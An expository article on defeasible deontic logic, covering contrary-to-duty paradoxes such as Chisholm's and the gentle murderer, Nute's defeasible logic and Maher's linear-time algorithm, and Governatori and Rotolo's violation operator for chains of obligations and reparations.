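# Reparation chains and the violation operator in defeasible deontic logic

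## Obligations that arise when other obligations are violated

Defeasible deontic logic is a rule-based way of reasoning about the obligations, permissions and prohibitions that apply to people, companies or computer programs. "Deontic" comes from a Greek expression for what is binding or proper, as Hilpinen and McNamara explain in *Deontic Logic*. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule blocks or beats it, which is how most legal rules with exceptions work. Researchers designed the logic so that a computer could draw conclusions quickly, and they have applied it to contracts, regulations and the conduct of software agents. Its violation operator (⊗) is a connective that lets a single rule state an obligation and what becomes obligatory if someone breaks it.

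Such a connective is needed because ordinary rules include obligations that come into force when someone violates another obligation. For example, a borrower must return library books by the due date, and a borrower who fails to do so must pay a fine. The duty to pay is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives more examples, such as the duty to apologise to a friend one has hurt. The best-known formal logic of obligation has no satisfactory way to express these obligations, and attempts to repair it make up a good part of the subject's history.

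### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logicians write Op for "it is obligatory that p", Pp for "it is permitted that p" and Fp for "it is forbidden that p". One operator is enough to define the others:

- Pp means ¬O¬p: p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
- Fp means O¬p: p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

If neither p nor its opposite is obligatory, p is indifferent. In their survey of the field, *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace these definitions to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright, who modelled them on necessity and possibility ("possible" means "not necessarily not"). The analogy fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is true, but people often don't do what they are obliged to do.

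### Violations and exceptions

Doing something a rule forbids is not a violation if an exception to the rule applies. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, discuss regulations for holiday cottages under which fences are forbidden, any fence that does go up must be white, and cottages by the sea may have a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence does not violate the ban, because the seaside exception means it does not apply to that cottage. An inland owner who puts up a white fence does violate the ban, and must pay any fine for breaking it even though the fence is the right colour.

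A violation can be hard to distinguish from an exception. Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, change the seaside permission into a duty to have a white fence if the cottage is next to a cliff. A white fence then satisfies both the cliff rule and the rule about colour, so the fence alone does not show whether its owner broke the ban. They count it as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the ban. The cliff rule cancels the ban for cottages next to a cliff, but elsewhere the ban remains in force and the fence violates it. Their motivation comes from legal reasoning, where offenders should have as little room as possible to pass off a crime as an exception.

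### Standard deontic logic

The system that most of the puzzles target is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It adds the following to ordinary propositional logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
- D: Op → Pp. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so p and ¬p are never both obligatory.
- A rule that makes every theorem obligatory.

A further rule, RM, follows from these. Under RM, the logical consequences of an obligation are also obligatory: if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq.

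The semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a non-empty set of ideal alternatives, in which everything goes as that world's norms require. Op is true when p holds in all of those alternatives, and Pp when p holds in at least one. A world is therefore either ideal or not.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm published the most discussed puzzle in 1963, in the four pages of *Contrary-to-duty imperatives and deontic logic*. It concerns a man called Jones:

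1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that, if Jones goes, he tells them to expect him.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. Jones does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The most literal translation is then Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The contradiction takes only a few steps:

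- By K, O(g → t) gives Og → Ot. Since Og holds, so does Ot: Jones ought to tell them.
- ¬g and ¬g → O¬t give O¬t: Jones ought not to tell them.
- By D, Ot gives Pt, which by definition is ¬O¬t. This contradicts O¬t.

Moving the O in sentences 2 and 3 does not fix the translation. The O stands outside the conditional in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3, and allowing either position in each sentence gives four combinations. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, tested all four in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and searches for counterexamples, and every one fails. The last column below adds what each version implies about whether Jones should tell his neighbours.

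| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong | Should Jones tell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction | Both Ot and O¬t |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 | Ot |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 | O¬t |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies | Nothing follows |

These redundant conditionals cannot be what the speaker meant, because the premises that yield each one also yield its opposite. Since g logically implies ¬g → x for every x, RM derives O(¬g → x) from Og. The duty to help therefore yields not only O(¬g → ¬t) but also "it ought to be that, if Jones does not go, he burns down their barn". Likewise, once Jones stays at home, g → Ot and g → O¬t are both true simply because g is false.

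The third row at least yields the right advice about telling. It treats sentences 2 and 3 alike, so the facts determine which one applies, but sentence 2 no longer adds anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces the paradox to two ways of detaching an obligation from a conditional. Deontic detachment goes from "Jones ought to go" and "it ought to be that if he goes, he tells" to "he ought to tell". Factual detachment goes from "Jones does not go" and "if he does not go, he ought not to tell" to "he ought not to tell". SDL allows both. Philosophers have tried giving up one or the other, and either choice removes the contradiction, but people seem to make both kinds of inference all the time.

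Another option is to apply deontic detachment until it is settled that Jones will not go, and factual detachment after that. McNamara and Prakken point out that this does not fit Chisholm's own story. Jones may decide to stay at home while he still has time to change his mind, so when he decides, it is not yet settled that he will not go.

Dropping axiom D and tolerating conflicting obligations does not help much either. Ot and O¬t would both remain, although nobody who hears the four sentences takes Jones to be in a moral dilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a single conflict would then make everything obligatory. Ot and O¬t combine into O(t ∧ ¬t), and since a contradiction implies every statement, RM lets us derive Op for any p.

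### The gentle murderer

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle is shorter and, in some respects, harder. Smith ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He kills her. Factual detachment gives "Smith ought to kill her gently". Killing her gently logically implies killing her, so by RM Smith ought to kill her. By D, this contradicts his obligation not to kill her.

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic, as Joaquin, in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, recounts. Part of what makes it hard is that popular replies to Chisholm get no grip on it. The killing and the gentleness happen at the same moment, so an appeal to time is useless. Some logicians had separated the circumstances in which a duty arises from the act that the duty concerns, but here both are acts. (With the white fence,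 both are states of affairs.)

That leaves RM as a possible source of the problem. There are independent reasons to dislike the rule, since it also lets us infer "you ought to post this letter or burn it" from "you ought to post this letter". Prakken and Sergot nevertheless want to keep it in some restricted form, because someone under a duty not to kill must be able to infer a duty not to kill by strangling. Castañeda's work suggested avoiding the problem by placing only the gentleness within the scope of the obligation, so that no duty to kill arises. This may well be right about the English sentence, but it is less clear how it would help with the fence example, where the regulation is about what sort of fence there must be.

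### What a usable logic has to do

To handle these puzzles, a logic has to keep the broken obligation in force after a violation and derive the new obligation that the violation triggers, without contradiction.

It is easy to get two of these by giving up the third. Some early proposals treated the new obligation as an exception that blocks the old one, much as the seaside clause blocks the ban on fences. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the violation, so the inland owner who paints the fence white owes nothing for having built it. Prakken and Sergot's objection that breaking a rule in some situation does not make the rule inapplicable to that situation seems decisive.

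Keeping both obligations creates a problem known as the pragmatic oddity. In SDL two obligations always combine into one, so Og and O¬t yield O(g ∧ ¬t): Jones ought to go to his neighbours' aid and not tell them he is coming. This is consistent, but the original norms were not meant to require it. The result is even odder when the broken duty is a promise and the new one is to apologise for breaking it. The logic therefore needs to record that one obligation holds because the other was violated, as well as listing both.

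### Replies before 2002

One family of replies addresses SDL's division of worlds into only two classes, ideal and non-ideal. "If you kill, kill gently" compares worlds that are all non-ideal, and SDL cannot rank them. Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 therefore ranked worlds by preference. They replaced O with a two-place operator O(q/p), read "given p, it ought to be that q", which is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. The best worlds contain no killing, and the best of the worlds with a killing contain a gentle one, so both of Smith's duties can hold. Jones's case works too, because the best worlds are those where he goes and tells, and among the worlds where he stays at home, those where he doesn't tell are better. However, this approach gives up factual detachment, so O(¬t/¬g) and the fact that Jones stays at home do not together imply an unconditional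 duty not to tell. Restoring factual detachment alongside deontic detachment brings back the contradiction.

In *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, Prakken and Sergot (1996) proposed reading such duties as contextual. A context is whatever an agent takes as settled when deciding what to do. For example, someone working out how to kill takes the killing as settled, but the lawgiver need not, and can still forbid it. It is difficult to say which of the original duties carry over into the context. If there is a general ban on offering cigarettes, but also a rule that a killer should offer the victim one first, does the ban still apply once a killing is under way? Prakken and Sergot acknowledged that their 1996 system answered some such questions wrongly, and their later paper used preference orderings to seek better answers.

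*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2003) observes that people obey or break norms, but that it makes no sense to call a norm true or false. Input/output logic therefore represents a norm as a pair (a, x), which means that x ought to be the case given the input a. In another cottage example, the cottage should have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the unrestricted system produces both a duty to have a fence and a duty not to have one. *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2001) resolves this conflict by keeping only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. This removes the general ban and leaves the duty to put up a fence and a sign.

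That is sensible advice for the owner, but the output no longer contains the ban or the duty not to keep a dog. The result also depends on how the ban is worded. Splitting it into "no fence" and "no dog" gives two conflicting answers, one with a duty to have a fence and one with a duty not to have one. Makinson and van der Torre raise this doubt themselves and leave it unresolved.

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) still uses Chisholm's and Forrester's examples as tests. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) identifies a problem with the 2022 version of a series of systems that José Carmo and Andrew Jones began in 1997. Its example is an exam graded A, B, C, D or F. The example assumes that the grade ought to be an A given an A or a B, and ought to be a C given a C or a D. The 2022 axioms then imply that, given a B, a C or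 a D, the grade ought to be a C, even though a B is available.

Governatori and Rotolo's *Logic of Violations* (2006) starts from the input/output view that logic should work on norms as parts of a whole code. It combines the original duty and the duty that repairs its violation in a single norm, written in that order with ⊗ between them, rather than ranking worlds.

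## Defeasible logic: rules, exceptions and priorities, 1987 to 2001

The violation operator joins obligations inside a rule, but the rules come from an older system, defeasible logic. This system handles exceptions, such as the seaside clause that lifts the ban on fences, but it does not distinguish what is the case from what ought to be. The philosopher Donald Nute developed a family of such logics. The most studied is his 1987 logic, in a formulation that David Billington published in 1993. Grigoris Antoniou, Billington, Guido Governatori and Michael Maher then worked out its properties at Griffith University in Australia.

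Nute pointed out in *Defeasible reasoning* (1988) that retracting a defeasible conclusion does not mean the earlier reasoning was faulty. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, assuming Tweety is a normal bird, and it is also reasonable to drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety has a broken wing.

### Facts, rules and priorities

The building blocks of the logic are literals, which are simple statements such as "Tweety is an emu" and their negations. If q is a literal, ~q is its opposite. A defeasible theory has up to five ingredients:

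- Facts are literals that are beyond dispute, such as "Tweety is an emu".
- Strict rules, A → q, carry certainty from their conditions to their conclusion. "Emus are birds" is a strict rule.
- Defeasible rules, A ⇒ q, support a conclusion that contrary evidence can defeat, as in "birds typically fly".
- Defeaters, A ⤳ q, can block the conclusion ~q but cannot establish q. With the defeater "heavy animals might not fly", we can no longer conclude that a heavy bird flies, but we can't conclude that it doesn't fly either.
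- The superiority relation lists priorities between rules. r > s means that r wins if both apply and they conflict.

Two rules conflict only when their conclusions are opposites, so a priority between any other pair has no effect. Inheritance networks, an earlier way of representing exceptions, automatically let the more specific information win. In defeasible logic, whoever writes the theory has to state the priorities, so "cottages by the sea may have a fence" beats "cottages may not have a fence" only if it is explicitly ranked higher.

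The conclusion of a strict rule is certain only when its conditions are certain. If the conditions are only defeasible conclusions, the strict rule has no more force than a defeasible one, and a defeasible rule with the opposite conclusion can block it. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues concede in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* that this may look counterintuitive, and they show how to rewrite any theory to separate the two uses of strict rules.

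### The three phases of a proof

A proof is a finite list of tagged literals, in which earlier lines justify each later one. There are four tags:

- +Δq: q follows from facts and strict rules alone.
- −Δq: it is demonstrable that q does not follow from them.
- +∂q: q is defeasibly provable.
- −∂q: it is demonstrable that q is not defeasibly provable.

Anything with the tag +Δ also gets +∂. Otherwise, a proof of +∂q has three phases:

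1. Put forward a strict or defeasible rule for q that is applicable, which means that every one of its conditions already has the tag +∂.
2. List every rule for ~q, including the defeaters.
3. Show that each rule on the list fails in one of two ways. Either one of its conditions has the tag −∂, so that the rule drops out, or some applicable strict or defeasible rule for q is superior to it.

There is also a side condition, −Δ~q, because no defeasible argument can succeed against a certainty.

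The pricing clauses of a sample contract that Governatori later used to introduce a contract language show these phases at work. Special orders carry a surcharge, but premium customers are exempt from it. Premium customers also get a discount, except on goods in promotion. As rules, the clauses are:

- r1: specialOrder ⇒ surcharge
- r2: premium ⇒ ¬surcharge
- r3: premium ⇒ discount
- r4: promotion ⇒ ¬discount
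- Priorities: r2 > r1 and r4 > r3

Suppose a premium customer places a special order for goods that are not in promotion. Rule r2 supports ¬surcharge, and its condition is a fact. The only opposing rule, r1, is applicable because this is a special order, but r2 is superior to it, which gives +∂¬surcharge. Rule r3 supports the discount, and the only rule against it, r4, requires a promotion. No fact or rule supports "promotion", so that literal has the tag −∂ and r4 is not applicable. This gives +∂discount without using the priority r4 > r3.

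| Facts | Surcharge | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| special order | +∂surcharge | neither discount nor ¬discount is provable |
| special order, premium | +∂¬surcharge | +∂discount |
| special order, premium, promotion | +∂¬surcharge | +∂¬discount |

In the first row, an ordinary customer has no provable claim to a discount, but this doesn't mean the contract denies one. The rules support ¬discount only when the goods are in promotion.

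The rule that beats an attacker in the third phase can differ from the rule put forward in the first. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with the platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur are each reasons to count it as a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are each reasons not to. Suppose the monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule, with no other priorities. Neither rule for "mammal" beats both attackers, but together they do, so it follows that the platypus is a mammal. A stricter version of the logic would require a single rule to beat every attacker, and so would not settle whether the platypus is a mammal.

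Defeaters can attack a conclusion in the second phase but can't counter attacks in the third. In another example from the same paper, birds usually fly, penguins don't, and genetically altered penguins might. The last of these is a defeater that ranks above the penguin rule, which ranks above the bird rule. For an altered penguin, the defeater stops us from concluding that it doesn't fly. We still can't conclude that it flies, because the penguin rule attacks the bird rule and only a strict or defeasible rule could defeat the penguin rule. Neither conclusion is provable, which seems right given that altered penguins only might fly.

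### When nobody has stated a priority

Without r2 > r1, the contract ranks neither rule above the other. When a premium customer places a special order, r1 supports the surcharge and r2 opposes it. Any proof of the surcharge fails in the third phase because r2 is applicable and unbeaten, and any proof of the exemption fails in the same way because of r1. The result is −∂surcharge and −∂¬surcharge.

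Defeasible logic is sceptical, meaning that when two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, it draws neither conclusion. Default logic, an alternative from 1980, would allow either rule to be applied, with a different result depending on the choice. The sceptical approach is probably better for a contract, since an invoice should not depend on which clause a program happened to read first. But it requires the drafter to state priorities explicitly, even those a lawyer might consider obvious, such as that an exemption overrides the charge it refers to.

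Scepticism also keeps the conclusions consistent. If the priorities contain no cycles, a literal and its opposite can both have the tag +∂ only if both have the tag +Δ, which means that the facts and strict rules already contradict each other. The logic cannot repair such a contradiction. Without the ban on cycles, r1 > r2 and r2 > r1 could both hold. Each rule would then beat the other in the third phase, and the surcharge and the exemption would both be provable.

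### Proving that something is not provable

To tag q with −∂, a derivation must go through every way of proving q and show that each one fails. It is not enough for a program to search for a proof and find none, because the search may have stopped too early.

The condition for −∂q comes from the condition for +∂q by a mechanical exchange. "Some" and "every" change places, and so do "and" and "or", and plus and minus tags. The principle of strong negation, which Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, adopted as a design rule, requires every pair of tags to match in this way. For −∂q, the exchange gives −Δq together with at least one of the following:

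- Every strict or defeasible rule for q has a condition with the tag −∂.
- The opposite is certain: +Δ~q.
- Some applicable rule for ~q is unbeaten, meaning that every strict or defeasible rule for q that ranks above it has a condition with the tag −∂.

Since failures are lines in the proof, anyone who doubts a conclusion can trace it back. Leaving out the Δ lines, the proof of the premium customer's discount is:

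1. −∂promotion, because there is no fact and no rule for it.
2. +∂premium, because it is a fact.
3. +∂discount, by r3, because line 1 removes the only opposing rule.

A supplier who disputes the discount can see that it depends on line 1. That line is about the theory, which contains no sign of a promotion. If there was a promotion that nobody recorded, the proof is still correct but the customer gets the wrong price. Adding the missing fact produces a new theory, in which +∂discount is no longer provable.

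Within a single theory, by contrast, no line of a proof needs revising. Once −∂promotion has been derived, no later line can overturn it, because it establishes that promotion cannot be defeasibly proved from the whole theory. The logic is also coherent, meaning that no literal can have both +∂ and −∂.

Some literals have neither tag. The simplest example is a theory whose only rule is p ⇒ p. Here p is never provable, but −∂p would require −∂p on an earlier line, so no finite proof can reach it. Loops like this can also affect other conclusions. If a drafter adds "whoever gets the discount is a premium customer" to the contract, and an ordinary customer places a special order for goods that are not in promotion, "premium" and "discount" depend on each other and neither gets a tag. Rule r2 is then never discarded, so the surcharge, which ought to be straightforward, is neither provable nor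 demonstrably unprovable.

Antoniou and colleagues describe a remedy. They write the logic as a short logic program and show that its treatment of failure depends on how one interprets "not" in that program. Loops stay undecided under the interpretation that matches Nute's logic, but −∂p follows from p ⇒ p under the well-founded semantics. Maher expected the well-founded variant to be slower, taking time that grows with the square of the theory's size.

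### Compiling away defeaters and priorities

Defeaters and priorities make theories easier to write, but they add nothing to what the logic can express. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* gives a procedure that turns any theory with acyclic priorities between conflicting rules into one with only strict and defeasible rules, and no facts, defeaters or priorities. The new theory contains extra literals but has the same conclusions in the original vocabulary.

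The most ingenious part is the removal of priorities. For each rule r, introduce a new literal, beaten(r), and split the rule in two, so that its conditions first support ¬beaten(r), which then supports the old conclusion. A priority becomes one more rule, by which the superior rule, if it is not itself beaten, provides a reason to think that the inferior one is. (The full construction uses two new literals per rule, because a defeater can block a conclusion without being able to reinstate one. One is enough when there are no defeaters.) The surcharge clauses become:

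- a: specialOrder ⇒ ¬beaten(r1)
- b: ¬beaten(r1) ⇒ surcharge
- c: premium ⇒ ¬beaten(r2)
- d: ¬beaten(r2) ⇒ ¬surcharge
- e: ¬beaten(r2) ⇒ beaten(r1)

For a premium customer with a special order, rule a supports ¬beaten(r1) and rule e supports its opposite. Neither rule has priority, so they deadlock as before and ¬beaten(r1) is unprovable. Rule b therefore cannot apply, and rule d supports ¬surcharge unopposed. The translation thus reproduces the effect of the priority through scepticism.

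Defeaters can be removed in a similar way. Two new literals replace each literal p, one for establishing p and one for blocking it. A defeater for p becomes an ordinary defeasible rule that affects only the blocking literal.

Without these features, the third phase of a proof is much simpler. No rule can be superior to another, so the phase succeeds only if every attacking rule has at least one condition tagged −∂.

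Removing facts can multiply the size of a theory by 3, removing defeaters by 3 and removing priorities by 4, so the whole procedure can multiply it by 36. The procedure also cannot always translate a theory piece by piece. Suppose one file contains two conflicting rules and a second file contains only the priority between them. Antoniou and colleagues prove that no translation of the second file alone can replace the priority and still give the right answers. An amendment that only ranks two existing clauses therefore requires translating those clauses again. Strict and defeasible rules cannot be removed, because nothing else in the logic can replace them.

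### Maher's linear-time algorithm

Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that, for defeasible theories without variables, an algorithm can compute every conclusion in time proportional to the size of the theory. Other logics of this general kind are usually slow. Sceptical reasoning in default logic, for example, is co-NP-hard even when the rules are very simple, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every input.

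"Size" here means the number of symbols in the theory, so rules with more conditions count for more, and each stated priority adds to the total. The bound covers computing the whole extension, which contains all the tagged conclusions, and not just answering one question.

The algorithm first compiles away the defeaters and priorities and adds a defeasible copy of each strict rule. It then keeps a list of conclusions that it has established but not yet used, takes them one at a time, and simplifies the rules:

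- After +∂p, it deletes p from the conditions of every defeasible rule. A rule with no conditions left provides a tentative reason for its conclusion.
- After −∂p, it deletes every defeasible rule that has p among its conditions. A literal with no rules left has no tentative reason in its favour.
- After each change of this sort, it checks the literal concerned and its opposite. If q has a tentative reason and ~q has none, and ~q is not certain, then +∂q goes on the list. If q is not certain and either lacks a tentative reason or faces one for ~q, then −∂q goes on the list.

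Strict rules get the same treatment, with Δ in place of ∂.

With "premium" and "specialOrder" as facts, the algorithm first removes the conditions of rules a and c in the compiled surcharge clauses, which gives tentative reasons for ¬beaten(r1) and ¬beaten(r2). No rule supports beaten(r2), so ¬beaten(r2) is provable, and the algorithm uses it to remove the conditions of rules d and e. Both beaten(r1) and ¬beaten(r1) then have tentative reasons, so both get −∂, and the algorithm deletes rule b, the last rule for "surcharge". This leaves +∂¬surcharge and −∂surcharge. Each of the five rules had one condition, which the algorithm removed once.

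The general argument for linear time is much the same. The algorithm never puts a condition back, so it deletes each occurrence of a literal at most once, and each rule at most once. After deleting a condition, it checks whether the rule has any left, and after deleting a rule, it checks whether the conclusion has any other rules. Each check takes constant time because the program stores the rules as linked lists, with one list for the conditions of each rule, one for the occurrences of each literal, and one for the rules for each conclusion. The program can therefore go directly to the next item to delete without searching the theory. Checking a literal against its opposite takes at most three look-ups. The compilation also takes linear time and enlarges the theory by at most a constant factor, so the total time is linear in the size of the original theory.

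Maher attributes the result to several features of the logic. A literal conflicts only with its opposite, so the program can identify from the start which rules can attack which. The priorities don't change during the computation. The logic also doesn't detect loops, which leaves the cases described above undecided but helps make it fast. Rules in a loop remain when the algorithm stops. Maher points out that these leftover rules help in understanding how a theory behaves, and a drafter could use them to find circular definitions.

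In practice the constant factor matters. Maher reported that an implementation ran very quickly on large theories that needed no compiling, but that compiling added a large overhead to the rest. Even so, Maher, Rock and colleagues found in *Efficient defeasible reasoning systems* that their early programs could handle theories with up to hundreds of thousands of rules.

### The cost of grounding

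Maher's theorem is about propositional theories, which contain no variables, but real rules nearly always have them. For example, "Premium customers pay no surcharge" applies to every customer and every order. Before the algorithm can start, someone has to replace the rule with all its instances, a step called grounding.

Maher's example has two birds, Ethel and Tweety. Four of its five rules contain a variable, so grounding gives 4 × 2 + 1 = 9 rules. The single priority, which ranks the broken-wing rule above the flying rule, becomes four, because each of the two broken-wing instances ranks above each of the two flying instances. Two of the four have no effect, since a rule about one bird's wing never conflicts with a rule about the other bird's flying.

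This hardly matters with two birds, but the number of instances grows quickly. A rule with v variables has Nᵛ instances if there are N named objects. Suppose a company's records name 100 customers, orders and suppliers in all. A rule about a customer and an order then has 10,000 instances, many of them meaningless because they put an order where a customer should be. If the rule also mentions the supplier, it has 1,000,000 instances, and with 1,000 names it has a billion. The algorithm still runs in linear time, but that time is proportional to the number of instances.

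*Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2020) showed that negative conclusions require especially heavy computation. To show that a literal is not provable, a program has to rule out every instance of every rule for it. If a rule has k variables that appear in its conditions but not in its conclusion, the program has to check Nᵏ instances for each negative conclusion, where N is the number of names. With 100,000 names and three such variables, a single conclusion requires 10¹⁵ checks. The tags that make the logic's conclusions traceable therefore also make it hard to scale up.

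Their solution was a new defeasible logic that derives positive conclusions without negative tags. It first computes a generous set of literals that might be provable, then discards any attacking rule that has a condition outside that set. In a case study, reasoning with this logic scaled to a billion facts. However, its conclusions don't always agree with those of the original, and its positive proofs no longer record why each opposing argument failed. Maher and colleagues also proved that inference in the new logic takes linear time without variables but is EXPTIME-complete with them, so some inputs still require exponential time. Those worst cases depend on rules with more and more variables, because for a fixed set of rules the number of instances grows only as a power of the number of names.

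Another approach is to generate only the rule instances that could matter. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) does this for ASPIC+, a related framework in which arguments built from strict and defeasible rules attack one another. The rules are translated into Datalog, a simple database query language, and a query engine finds the combinations of names worth substituting for the variables. Most earlier ASPIC+ software assumed that the rules had no variables, and Diller and colleagues describe grounding as a potential major bottleneck. The amount of computation depends heavily on the application. A contract between two named companies with a dozen open orders has few instances, whereas a marketplace with 100,000 traders could have too many to list.

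## The violation operator, 2002 to 2006

The priorities of defeasible logic work well for exceptions, but a violated duty has to stay in force alongside the duty that repairs it. Governatori and Rotolo developed a separate logic for the violation operator, ⊗. *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations* presented a preliminary version in 2002, and the journal article followed in 2006. Both versions are Gentzen systems, which define a connective by a rule for introducing it and a rule for eliminating it. Neither contains defeasible rules or priorities.

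### Violations as a special kind of exception

Governatori and Rotolo start from the idea that a norm nobody could break would be pointless. "Kill or do not kill", for example, gives nobody a reason to do anything. Real legal systems provide for violations by attaching sanctions to them, and the legal theorist Hans Kelsen described legal obligations as norms that stipulate sanctions. Someone subject to such a norm can either comply or accept the sanction. Governatori and Rotolo call the sanction an exception to the original duty, because it is an acceptable outcome that departs from what the lawgiver primarily wanted.

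Governatori and Rotolo agree with Prakken and Sergot that a violation, unlike an ordinary exception, does not stop the original rule from applying. In their system, the repairing duty cannot override the original one, and complying with the original duty is ranked as better than violating it and making repair. This account fits library fines better than murder, since few people would call prison an acceptable alternative to not killing. But the formal system requires only the ranking, which is plausible in both cases.

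The formal version of the idea uses the consequence sign ⊢, with conditions on its left and obligations on its right. If there is nothing on the left, the obligation is unconditional. In a classical Gentzen system, a comma on the left means "and", a comma on the right means "or", and a formula may cross the sign if it changes from positive to negative or back. Take the library rules:

1. ⊢ return. A borrower must return the book on time.
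2. ¬return ⊢ fine. A borrower who does not must pay a fine.
3. ⊢ return, fine. This comes from line 2 by moving ¬return across the sign.

In classical logic, line 3 would mean "return the book or pay the fine", with neither preferred. "Return, or if not return then fine" is classically equivalent to the same plain "or". Governatori and Rotolo therefore drop the classical rules that let formulas on the right change places. The right-hand side becomes an ordered list, in which each item is due if all the earlier ones fail. They write the comma in that list as ⊗, so line 3 becomes ⊢ return ⊗ fine.

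### Rules for building and shortening chains

The introduction rule, ⊗I, extends this step to chains of any length. Γ and Δ stand for sets of conditions, and a and c for stretches of chain that may be empty:

- From Γ ⊢ a ⊗ b₁ ⊗ … ⊗ bₙ ⊗ c and Δ, ¬b₁, …, ¬bₙ ⊢ d, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ a ⊗ b₁ ⊗ … ⊗ bₙ ⊗ d.

Suppose the library also requires anyone who neither returns the book nor pays the fine to hand in their library card. Here b₁ is "return", b₂ is "fine", and the rule gives return ⊗ fine ⊗ card.

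The old tail c does not appear in the conclusion, because d responds to the same failures. If a further norm requires late borrowers to apologise, ⊗I produces a separate chain, return ⊗ apology, and the longer chain stays. A late borrower then owes both the fine and the apology, which the system expresses with two chains because it has no symbol for "and".

The violation operator ⊗ can come close to "or" when two chains list the same two repairs in opposite orders. In one example, John eats a cake that his mother was keeping for guests, and she tells him to buy another or apologise. The chains ¬eat ⊗ buy ⊗ apologise and ¬eat ⊗ apologise ⊗ buy together have this effect, since either act repairs the violation under both.

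The elimination rule, ⊗E, deals with contradictory repairs:

- From Γ ⊢ a ⊗ b ⊗ c and Δ ⊢ a ⊗ ¬b ⊗ d, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ a ⊗ c.

If one notice requires late borrowers to pay at the desk or else hand in their cards, and another forbids them to pay at the desk, the two instructions about payment cancel out, leaving return ⊗ card. If neither notice mentions cards, only the duty to return the book is left. The paper concedes that contradictory repairs are a "perhaps bizarre" way of restating the original duty.

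Chains also obey several equations, in which ⊤ is something always true and ⊥ something impossible:

- (a ⊗ b) ⊗ c ≡ a ⊗ (b ⊗ c). Brackets make no difference to "return the book, failing that pay the fine, failing that hand in your card".
- a ⊗ b ⊗ a ≡ a ⊗ b. A later duplicate disappears: "pay, failing that apologise, failing that pay" is just "pay, failing that apologise".
- a ⊗ ¬a ≡ ⊤. "Return the book, and if you don't, keep it" is satisfied whatever the borrower does.
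- a ⊗ ⊤ ≡ ⊤ and ⊤ ⊗ a ≡ ⊤. "Return the book, failing that let two and two be four" cannot be left unsatisfied either.
- a ⊗ ⊥ ≡ a and ⊥ ⊗ a ≡ a. If the repair is to be in two cities at once, nobody can perform it, so it may as well not be there.

Deleting duplicates makes sense only because the language does not represent time. A contract might require payment by Friday, failing that a written apology, and failing that payment by the end of the month. To express this, the drafter would have to use different literals for the two payments.

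A final rule derives ⊥ from Γ ⊢ a and Δ ⊢ ¬a, which indicates a genuine conflict of norms. It applies only if the conditions in Γ and Δ can hold together and the code contains no reparation for a violation of either norm. "Close the gate" and "leave the gate open" conflict, but adding "if the gate is open, post a guard" removes the conflict, because someone can now obey the second instruction by leaving the gate open and repair the violation of the first by posting a guard. Adding a norm can therefore remove a conclusion, so the logic is nonmonotonic.

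### Redundant norms

⊗I produces new norms without removing the old ones, so the system also needs to identify which norms are redundant. One norm subsumes another if it already contains everything the other requires. Γ ⊢ a ⊗ b ⊗ c, where each letter may stand for a stretch of chain, subsumes a norm in the following cases:

- The norm has the same conditions and only the beginning of the chain. Return ⊗ fine ⊗ card subsumes return ⊗ fine.
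- The norm has the failure of a as an extra condition, and b as its obligation. The same library chain subsumes "if the book is not returned, pay the fine".
- The norm has the failure of b as an extra condition, and its obligation is a, with or without an initial part of c after it. The chain subsumes "if the fine is not paid, return the book, or failing that hand in your card".

The 2002 version had no counterpart to the last case.

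Governatori and Rotolo call the norms that a lawgiver has issued a normative code. The code and the rules for deriving further norms together form an implicit normative system. Applying those rules until they produce no new norms, and then deleting any norm that another subsumes, gives the explicit normative system. Each remaining norm then includes its own repairs, so a reader need not look for them elsewhere in the code.

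### Ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal situations

A situation is a set of literals. With respect to a single norm it is:

- ideal, if it does not violate the norm;
- sub-ideal, if it violates the primary obligation but satisfies one of the repairs;
- non-ideal, if it violates the primary obligation and every repair.

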